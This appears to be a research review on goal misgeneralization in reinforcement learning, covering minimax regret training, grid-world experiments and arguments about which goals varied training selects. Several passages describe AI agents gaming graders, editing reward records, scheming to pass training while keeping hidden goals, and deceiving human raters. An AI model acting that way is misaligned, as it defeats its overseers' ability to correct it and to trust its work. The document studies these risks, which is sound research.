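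A designer who wants to vary the right feature also has to guess which proxy the agent will learn, and the evidence on that is mixed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more than colour for maze agents trained to reach coloured shapes. The strongest argument for the first view is that an adversary that searches for failures doesn't have to guess the proxy, because any proxy that loses reward somewhere produces regret there.

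### Levels that separate the proxy from the goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the argument precise by classifying levels using an intended reward function and a proxy reward function. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible intended return.

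Suppose a mouse is meant to find the cheese in a maze but has learned to go to the top-left corner. When the cheese is in that corner, both goals lead the mouse to the same place. Putting the cheese elsewhere usually reveals which goal the mouse has learned, unless walls block every path to the cheese and every policy earns zero reward.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the share in deployment, where β is larger than α and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The danger is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one, as in the CoinRun experiment.

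### The two theorems

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so both theorems concern any policy within a tolerance ε of the best. Let V be the average intended return. The first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem covers the standard objective, which is to maximise the average return over the training levels. If α ≤ ε, some policy π is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

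V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < max V(π′; deployment) − βC

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In words, if distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy that always pursues the proxy can count as well trained and still lose more than βC in deployment. The proof is short. The proxy policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

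The second theorem covers minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve, then for every distribution Λ over the levels

V(π; Λ) ≥ max V(π′; Λ) − ε

An agent that observes the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every level, however rarely the original generator produces it. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best under every distribution of levels is an approximate minimax regret policy.

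Suppose 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing and training finds a policy within 1% of the best. Every level is solvable, and success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the best policy averages 1. A policy that follows the proxy fails on the distinguishing levels and averages 0.995, a shortfall of 0.005, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same policy scores 0 there. A regret-maximising adversary would select only the distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is 1, a hundred times the tolerance.

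The adversary exposes the proxy only if following it on a distinguishing level produces a loss larger than the tolerance. If that loss is only 0.008, perhaps from a short detour, the policy stays within the tolerance under both objectives. Such a proxy is nearly harmless as measured by the reward function. But the loss would also be only 0.008 if the detour went through something valuable that the reward function leaves out.

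The first theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. Many policies fall within the tolerance, and which one training produces depends on what the network learns most easily. The second theorem holds for all of them, but it assumes an adversary that always finds the worst distribution of levels. If the adversary falls short of the maximum regret by η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

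The guarantee also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. When it cannot, the guarantee loosens further, by the gap between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest regret achievable on the deployment levels. In Beukman and colleagues' example of identical-looking T-mazes, no agent can avoid a worst-case regret of 1, but an agent could reach zero regret in the ordinary mazes, so the gap is 1. Since the maximum reward in an ordinary maze is 0.9, the theorem guarantees nothing about those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to Beukman and colleagues' repeated version of the regret game as a remedy. The problem may be worse for a language model, which often cannot observe what its user meant, than for a mouse that sees its whole maze.

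### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three 13-by-13 grid worlds with randomly placed walls. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels needed before agents trained with domain randomization pursued the intended goal.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
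| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The classification is approximate, especially in Keys and Chests, where picking up extra keys has no downside if they lie on the way to a chest.

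The researchers trained agents on mixtures in which distinguishing levels made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and also on mixtures with none and with nothing else. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and with ACCEL, which also edits them. Each regret-based method ran with two kinds of score:

- **Estimated regret** is the highest return ever recorded on a level minus the agent's current average there.
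- **Exact regret** replaces the recorded maximum with the best possible return, which a solver computes. If the shortest route to the cheese takes 20 steps, for example, the best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. In Keys and Chests, the solver compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect things.

The agents that failed were competent. They nearly always scored well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they went to the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys.

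At many shares of distinguishing levels, regret-based training kept agents on the intended goal and domain randomization did not. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Training records show that regret-based training worked because, in most cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than the underlying generator produced them, which gave the agent many more chances to lose reward by following the proxy.

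Keys and Chests was the exception, with domain randomization doing better than ACCEL with estimated regret. An agent rarely opens many chests by chance when the maze has only three, so the highest recorded return is often too low. If the agent has never opened more than one chest and still opens one each time, its estimated regret is zero, though its true regret could be close to 2. ACCEL then fills its collection with edited copies of the wrong levels, and because it is more flexible than PLR, it does worse.

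The best result in these experiments therefore depends on a solver, which exists only because the worlds are tiny. Nobody has an algorithm that computes the best possible return for repairing a large program. Better estimates of regret would make the first view more credible, but current estimates are unreliable even in simple mazes.

Some of the regret-based methods' advantage over domain randomization could come from extra computation, since their runs took about twice as long on the same hardware. Further experiments in Cheese on a Dish make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the total, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after more than 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

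The size of the problem also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in one, because the researchers wanted a clear case of misgeneralization. With one layer for each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding dish layers hurt domain randomization badly and the regret-based methods very little. The 10% and 1% thresholds are therefore specific to these worlds, and in CoinRun a share of 2% was enough.

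An adversary that only makes levels hard for the agent doesn't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the regret score with one that favours levels where the agent earns little reward, and the agents failed even on non-distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, under most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels this adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner.

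### Levels the adversary cannot reach

PLR can replay a distinguishing level only after the generator has produced one. The main version of ACCEL could copy and vary such levels but not create them, because its edits moved walls and the mouse but not the cheese. When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, neither method had any to amplify.

In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese, separate it from the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its collection with distinguishing levels even when the starting mixture contained none, and the agents learned the intended goal, including when regret was estimated. The adversary had no information about which proxy the agent had learned, but the researchers had given it an edit that could break the link between the proxy and the reward. In a larger environment, designers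 would have to make such edits possible even for proxies nobody has thought of.

Generators that write code can change environments in many more ways. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies that act in them, as opponents in a zero-sum game. This kind of training aims to produce a policy that performs well across many environments. But an agent that follows a proxy also performs well until it meets an environment where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, so a test of goals would have to include such environments.

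An experiment with a language model shows what can happen when training omits a whole class of tasks. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate two characters. Each multiple-choice question was labelled A or B. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, while "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage, the model played each character about half the time.

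Reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers, then made the model become Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions themselves were identical. Training only on B questions made the model become Bob. Similar results with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, suggest that the effect isn't limited to one small network.

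In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, the B questions are distinguishing levels for the rule "answer only when the label is A", and training included none of them. The result partly supports the first view, because it shows how much depends on whether training includes those levels. It also shows that training can make a model more accurate on one set of questions while teaching it to refuse the same questions under another label. However, the researchers planted both characters deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces similar ones. They also did not test an adversary that could change the labels.

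Some labels would be hard for any adversary to reproduce. In another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, tasks carried dates. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. A generator can write a false date into a task, but it may be unable to imitate everything else that separates real use from training, and a capable model might notice the difference.

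### A correct reward where the goals part

Finding a distinguishing level helps only if the reward there favours the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption and warn that reward functions may be wrong in rare situations. If the code that scores the maze also rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, more training on unusual levels would strengthen the proxy.

A reward can also be correct throughout training and still not determine which goal the agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent rewarded by a fallible evaluator, such as one trained to predict whether code is correct, may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was right. Only cases where the evaluator makes a mistake can distinguish honesty from simulation, and in those cases the mistake determines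 the reward. An agent that simulates the evaluator perfectly therefore has no regret on any level. A search for high-regret levels would find none for that agent, but would find levels where the honest agent is penalised for disagreeing with the evaluator.

One response is to check the agent against many separate requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. A model that predicts ordinary driving slightly better can score higher on average while responding much worse to rare hazards, for the same arithmetical reason as in the first theorem. They propose a family of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, its own set of situations and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. The aim is to minimise

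P(average loss on the requirement > τ)

which is the probability that the agent violates a requirement drawn at random from the family. Once the car imitates ordinary driving well enough, further improvement there cannot make up for a failure on hazards.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is needed to tell whether success on the training requirements extends to the rest of the family. They score each violation by its squared size, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the difference in average score between new and training requirements to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method takes about 3,500 new requirements with 10 examples each, plus the same total number of examples from the training requirements. This test would catch an agent that had learned only the requirements it trained on.

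But averaging over requirements can hide a rare one, as averaging over levels can hide a rare level. If an agent violates only the requirements that make up 0.5% of the family, its violation rate is 0.5%. Designers can give hazards more weight, but only if they know which hazards to include. An adversary could search the family for the worst violation, but people would still have to write requirements that reflect what they want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave writing such requirements as an open problem.

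### Outside the training levels

The second theorem limits the agent's loss on every level in the space that the adversary can search, but not on other levels. It concerns the agent's return, regardless of the goal that produces it, so an agent that pursues the cheese and one that pursues the score itself could both satisfy it.

Brown and Young's experiments give some idea of what agents do in situations that training didn't cover. They trained 108 agents in mazes that contained one rewarded object, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, the researchers put two objects in each maze, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, and recorded which one the agent reached first.

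For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, fitted to some of the agent's choices. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had therefore acquired orderly preferences that their training did not specify, since nothing in training had rewarded consistency between objects that never appeared together.

Agents often kept their preferences from the first training stage after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of training could change their final preferences. In a curriculum that starts with easy levels, a proxy learned early could therefore reduce what the agent learns from later levels.

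However, the mazes used for these findings contained only one object at each stage of training, so the agent lost no reward by keeping an old preference. An adversary that could put both objects in one maze would create a distinguishing level and penalise the older preference, but it could not do this for an object outside its level space.

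## The case that constantly changing training selects for general goals

The second view is about which goals remain once proxies tied to one kind of level stop being rewarded. Its supporters argue that no fixed routine works for long when the environment keeps changing, so the agents that keep scoring well are those that plan towards an objective that applies everywhere. That objective might be the intended one, or it might be getting a high score. The argument comes mostly from theoretical texts published between 2019 and 2025, and much of it concerns systems more capable than any that existed at the time.

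### Why variety favours search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training will produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A trained network may be a large collection of rules of thumb, or it may contain a planner with its own objective.

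Their case that variety favours planners rests on a small model. Training has a budget of P bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. It can spend the budget on tuning the agent's behaviour separately for each of N situations, or on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whatever situation the agent meets. If the procedure costs f(x) bits to build, each situation receives a total of

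(P − f(x)) / N + x

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Suppose the budget is 1,000 bits, and a search procedure uses 500 of them and contributes 20 bits to each situation. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while tuning plus search gives 70. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits and tuning plus search gives 25. The two are equal at 25 situations, and adding search gives more bits per situation above that number.

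A preference for compact solutions also favours general ones. A list of every turn through one long maze takes more space than a short algorithm that finds a path through any maze, so training that favours compact solutions might produce a general path-finder even from a single maze.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its main assumption, that every situation needs a completely different policy, is strong. If situations share rules, tuning for one also helps with others. A thousand imitation apps that all keep records in a database may be closer to ten situations than to a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that developers in 2019 used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours rules of thumb over search. Search becomes easier when a network can store intermediate results, as language models do when they write out their reasoning before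 acting.

### Goals with a broad scope

A planner needs an objective, but the model does not specify which one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that capable agents will probably learn some "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, to many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. Very broad training could produce such goals directly, but the paper considers it more likely that an agent will learn a goal in abstract terms and apply it outside its training. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. A broad goal can also be simpler than a narrow one, since "follow instructions" has fewer conditions than "follow instructions in English".

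The paper proposes a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, agents will learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. Varied training breaks many accidental correlations between goals and reward, so the prediction depends on which correlations remain.

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra considers a hypothetical model, Alex, which a company trains with human feedback on tasks ranging from games to software to business advice. She argues that Alex would learn to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who score it and disregarding what they intended whenever that raised its score. One remedy she considers is more diverse training, which could stop Alex from settling on a bad habit that happened to be rewarded in one kind of situation. But she expects that Alex would still seek the highest score and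 that diversity would change only what it had to do to get one.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes agents that want reward within the current episode from schemers, which seek it as a means to power later. Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model (2025) treats training as selection among motives, where a motive gains influence if training reinforces the behaviour it causes. Very different motives can do equally well, including reward-seeking, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

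### The invariance argument

Together, these texts support an argument with four premises:

1. Surface cues and local objectives change from one environment to the next.
2. A motive tied to a particular cue or local objective therefore stops earning reward.
3. Some targets lead to reward in every environment.
4. Training strengthens the motives behind rewarded actions and weakens the others.

On this argument, long training in changing environments favours motives directed at the targets that stay constant. A habit of checking the orders table in an online shop is useless in a maze, but a motive to do whatever earns a pass is useful in both.

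There are at least five candidates for the constant target:

- Following the instruction, which states the task in each environment.
- Satisfying the grader, whatever it happens to check.
- Getting reward, the number that enters the training update. This differs from satisfying the grader only if the agent can change the number without passing the check, for instance by editing the file that records it.
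- Gaining useful resources, such as money, information or access, which help with many tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives this as a correlation that could survive a wider range of tasks.
- A long-term goal served by scoring well. The agent wants something that lies beyond its training and expects a high score to protect that goal or to get the agent deployed.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the long-term goal with an agent in a grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can modify it only after each of the first two episodes. If it goes to B in the first episode, the update makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times. This scheming makes sense only if the agent expects the updates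 to end. If it does, almost any goal that extends across updates would produce the same good behaviour in training.

The table shows the reward that competent agents with each of the five targets receive. In the last column, the test suite contains a mistake, so a correct repair fails and an incorrect one passes.

| Target | Maze: reach the cheese | Shop: cancel an order | Repository: fix a bug | Repository with a faulty test |
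|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfying the grader | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Getting reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaining useful resources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A long-term goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five agents earn full reward wherever the instruction and the grader agree. They would also earn full reward in a hundred more environments like the first three, so variety alone cannot select for one target over another.

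The row for resources assumes an agent that expects high scores to bring it more resources later. A simpler drive to pick up whatever looks useful loses reward in some environments, as it did in Keys and Chests when keys were plentiful. Varied training can remove this simpler drive, but not the drive to score well now in order to gain resources later.

Agents with different goals can behave identically even when the training data contain enough information to tell those goals apart. Hubinger and colleagues describe an environment where pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent gets a reward when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light both press the button as often as they can, and training acts only on their behavior.

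### The score-seeker with zero regret

Regret-based training doesn't solve this problem. An agent that wants only a high score and always gets the highest one available has zero regret on every level, just like an agent that perfectly simulates its evaluator. The score-seeking agent is therefore a complete success by the standard used in the minimax regret theorems.

The agent that follows instructions has regret wherever the grader is wrong. Suppose 5 levels in 10,000 have the faulty test from the table. With random sampling, this agent averages 0.9995 and the score-seeker averages 1, a difference so small that it might never affect training. An adversary that maximises regret would select only the five faulty levels, where the instruction-follower earns 0. The same search that is so good at exposing a preference for the corner of a maze would then train the agent to disregard its instructions.

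Cotra makes a similar point without using regret. Straightforward honesty can at best match playing the training game in expected reward, and only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could see that deception would earn more reward.

However, real score-seekers would not always get the highest score. They have to guess what the grader checks, and if the check is hidden, they may guess wrong and lose reward. An agent that does the task avoids that risk as long as the grader is accurate. Hidden, accurate graders would therefore give instruction-following some advantage over clumsy score-seeking, but a more capable score-seeker would learn that doing the task is usually the best guess.

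Hubinger and colleagues discuss how hard it would be for adversarial training to single out the intended objective. For every objective that is easier to reach, training has to include a situation where it conflicts with the intended one and the agent does better by following the intended one. If shorter objectives are easier to reach, about a million are easier than one 20 bits long, and about a billion are easier than one 30 bits long. One level can rule out many objectives, so far fewer levels may be needed. But no level can rule out the objective of getting the reward, because no other objective earns more on any level.

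### How training breaks a tie

If two networks take the same actions in every training environment, they earn the same returns, so no measure based on returns can distinguish between them. Which one training produces then depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions before others that score equally well. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen's work, stresses that motives that produce almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an agent's motives might change when the agent reflects on them.

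A bias towards simplicity probably favours general goals over long lists of local ones, but it is less clear which general goal it favours. "Get a high score" takes few words to state, but acting on it requires some understanding of how scores arise. An agent that works out the objective from its surroundings doesn't need to store a full description of it. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this difference in storage could favour agents that treat the objective as a fact about their situation over agents that hold it as their own goal. Some of the favoured agents would sincerely defer to whatever the objective turned out to be, and others would comply only for strategic reasons.

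A bias towards speed could have the opposite effect. A score-seeker in a new environment has to work out what the grader will accept, and a schemer also has to look for the right moment to stop cooperating. An agent that cares about the task itself can skip both. On a long task, however, this extra reasoning might be a small part of the total.

Speed can also favour local proxies. People enjoy food and avoid pain without first calculating how these affect the number of their descendants, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training could similarly give an agent ready-made proxies that spare it such calculations. Proxies save more calculation in a more complex environment, which also offers more candidate proxies. This weakens the second premise, because variety makes good proxies more useful while making bad ones lose reward, and a proxy can last if its link to reward is stable enough.

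The order in which an agent learns things may also matter. Gradient-based training improves a network in small steps, so an objective that needs few supporting parts can start to increase reward before one that needs many. If an agent gets full reward by following instructions, group relative policy optimization makes no further change on those tasks. To displace instruction-following, a score-seeking motive would have to develop earlier or earn more reward elsewhere. Likewise, a proxy that developed first would stay until some environment penalised it.

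Cotra is sceptical of relying on such biases. She thinks it is dangerous to assume that deep learning will be powerful enough to transform the world but will still produce good behaviour when something else predictably earns a higher score. Her objection is convincing where score-seeking earns more than good behaviour, but much weaker where they earn the same. She still expects the training game to be the more likely result in that case, but does not defend that claim in the essay.

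Carlsmith gives some weight to the counting argument that many long-term goals would motivate an agent to score well as a means to power, while few goals match what the designers intended. But the number of goals in each group doesn't determine how likely training is to reach them. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that training a sufficiently capable and goal-directed model by standard methods would produce a schemer.

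### Changing environments and broad ones

Much of the argument about changing environments would apply equally to a broad distribution that never changes. Two training runs could use the same 1,000 environments, with one mixing them throughout and the other presenting each for a while and then dropping it. A policy that is best in all 1,000 environments would be the same in both runs.

The runs could still produce different agents. In the second run, a routine for a dropped environment no longer earns reward, and later updates may overwrite it. If each environment appears only briefly, an agent that adapts quickly also earns more reward than one that needs a long time to form a routine. But quick adaptation is rewarded just as much in a fixed distribution so large that the agent rarely meets the same environment twice. The second premise therefore depends on how often the agent faces something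 unfamiliar, whether or not the distribution changes.

An adaptive curriculum adds another pressure, because it moves training to levels where the agent still fails. Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy when they compared adaptive with fixed difficulty, so their results don't show whether the agents' goals differed.

The third premise also applies to more than the five targets listed above. Anything that a generator doesn't vary is a constant, including trivial features of its own design. For example, Agent World Model may have trained one of its agents to make unnecessary tool calls. That habit would survive a change from a shop to a veterinary clinic just as well as a desire for reward would.

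### A formal relative

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the closest formal counterpart to the invariance argument in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It applies to supervised learning, where a model predicts labels instead of acting. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand may learn to recognise the background. The proposed remedy is to collect data from several environments in which the link between background and animal varies, and to look for features whose relation to the label stays the same.

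Let Φ be a function that extracts features from the input, w a classifier that uses those features, and Rₑ the average error in environment e. The method seeks

min over Φ, w: Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), such that w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

The condition rules out features that include the background, because the best way to use them differs between environments and no single w can satisfy it. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty that grows when the classifier could be improved for a particular environment.

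"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the label depended on whether the digit was below five. Random errors in the labels limited a classifier based on shape to 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A classifier trained the ordinary way relied on colour and got about 17% of test images right, while one trained with invariant risk minimization got about 67%.

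Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such condition. It averages reward over environments, much as ordinary training averaged error over the coloured digits. A shortcut that earns high reward in most environments can therefore survive even if it fails in the rest. The invariance method also requires a label for the environment each example came from, and it penalises features whose usefulness varies. In the invariance argument, variety is supposed to discourage reliance on such features without a penalty. This works only if the failures are frequent or severe enough to bring down the average reward.

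Invariant risk minimization also takes the labels as given. If the people who labelled the images made the same mistake in every environment, the method would keep the mistake because it would be as stable as the true pattern. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent would learn whatever the graders consistently reward, including their shared errors. The condition also cannot separate two features that match perfectly in every training environment, as the instruction and the grader do in the first three columns of the table.

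### General ability and general goals

The evidence that varied training produces general abilities is much stronger than the evidence that it produces general goals. Part of the evidence for general abilities is a proof in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment.

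Their agent receives a goal as an input, in the form of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. It succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let P be the true chance that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals of up to 101. In the proof, the agent makes a series of choices, each between two incompatible goals. Because the agent is competent, each choice indicates which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough choices make it possible to estimate the probability. A second theorem shows that an agent that handles only immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about these probabilities.

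Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate models in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole environment and that the environment stays fixed while the goals vary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers agents that observe only part of their environment. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt is closer to training in changing environments. They found that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned which things cause which.

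These results support one part of the second view. An agent that wanted a high score in every environment would need to predict what raises the score, and varied training could give it that ability. But the theorem applies to an agent that is given its goal, and the same world model would serve any goal it received. The XLand agents learned to pursue new goals in new worlds skillfully, and nothing in their training required them to have a lasting goal of their own. The theorem also does not establish that an agent uses its model to plan.

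Richens and colleagues use an agent's goal and its behaviour to recover its model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from the agent's behaviour and a description of the environment. Earlier work that they cite found that fully determining the reward function requires the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments. To distinguish an instruction-follower from a score-seeker, an observer would need to see the agent in some environments where the instruction and the score call for different actions.

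## The case that training produces habits tied to their context

On the third view, unlike the first two, an agent's behaviour may not come from a single goal. Training strengthens whatever computation led to reward in the situation where it occurred, so training in many environments may leave an agent with many conditional habits, such as checking the orders table in a shop environment and running the tests in a repository. The agent's apparent goal would then depend on which habits a situation triggers.

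### What reward does to a network

*Shard Theory*, a series of essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), developed the best-known version of this view. In it, Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target. In the algorithms he discusses, reward determines how the network changes but need not appear in the agent's own calculations. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, such as those that recognised the rubbish, planned a path and closed the gripper. It can strengthen a plan to gain reward only if such a plan was already guiding the robot.

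How much an action gains also depends on how often the agent tries it. Consider a simple policy that gives each action a score and uses a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. When the agent makes a single choice, the expected push on the score of action a is proportional to

π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where π(a) is the probability of trying the action, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the robot bins the rubbish half the time for a reward of 1, has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing a button that gives 10, and otherwise earns nothing. Binning gets a push of about 0.25 and the button about 0.0000095, roughly 26,000 times less. In 10,000 attempts there is only about a 1% chance that the robot ever presses the button, and until it does, it learns nothing from the larger reward.

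Pope and Turner call the influences that training leaves behind "shards", and first used the idea to explain human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and these come to influence later decisions in similar situations. The Alignment Forum's entry *Shard Theory* adds that shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough for researchers to model them as parties to a negotiation. A shard can therefore involve planning, but unlike a general goal, it is active only in some situations.

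### Two goals in one maze network

One of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese shows this kind of dependence on context. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block at the top right of the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network in about 5,000 mazes with a fork, where one way led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. It went to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Using three distances between the cheese, the fork and the corner, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

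Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent towards a chosen part of the maze.

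The same behaviour could come from a single goal that trades off the cheese against the corner. The three distances also leave much of the choice unexplained. But the result shows that a fairly small network (3.5 million parameters) can steer towards different targets in different mazes without changing its weights.

### Skills that stay with their environment

If training attaches behaviour to a context, improvements should transfer well between tasks in the same environment and poorly to other environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in five text environments. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60.1 points. Training a 3-billion-parameter model in a simulated house raised its score there from 13.2 to 91.8, but raised its scores in the other four environments by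 only 4.9 points on average. Training the same model in a grid world instead lowered its score in the house to 4.5. Training on a mixture of environments gave more balanced results.

A trained habit can depend on something as small as the name of a command. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) renamed the two actions of a web-shopping agent that had learned from example attempts, changing "search" and "click" to "find" and "press". The agent's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) also found that only part of the gains from training on examples remained when the interface was reworded.

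Reinforcement learning does not reliably remove this dependence. When Tajdini and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to call tools, its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 73.3% on the original interface but only from 33.9% to 40.6% on altered ones, widening the gap from 29.8 to 32.7 points. Many of the altered interfaces included a cheaper or faster tool under an unfamiliar name. However, most of the gap existed before training, and in a newer 4-billion-parameter model it narrowed slightly. Lv, Wu and colleagues found in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) that agents trained by either method did worse when requests, tools or observations changed.

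In training, an agent that reads the tool descriptions and one that recognises familiar names make the same calls and earn the same reward. Varying the interface doesn't fully solve this, because an agent can learn a separate response to each variation. Tajdini and colleagues therefore gave the tools neutral labels and penalised the smaller model for choosing differently when the same tools had different labels. Accuracy on altered interfaces was 56.1% with the penalty and 54.2% with only neutral labels and varied interfaces. They trained each method only once, so the penalty's contribution is uncertain.

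A model can also learn a special response to a cue while keeping its ordinary ability. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on annotated multiple-choice questions and controlled how often the annotation marked the correct option. The more reliable the annotation was in training, the more the models followed it. On one benchmark, they still answered accurately without the annotation.

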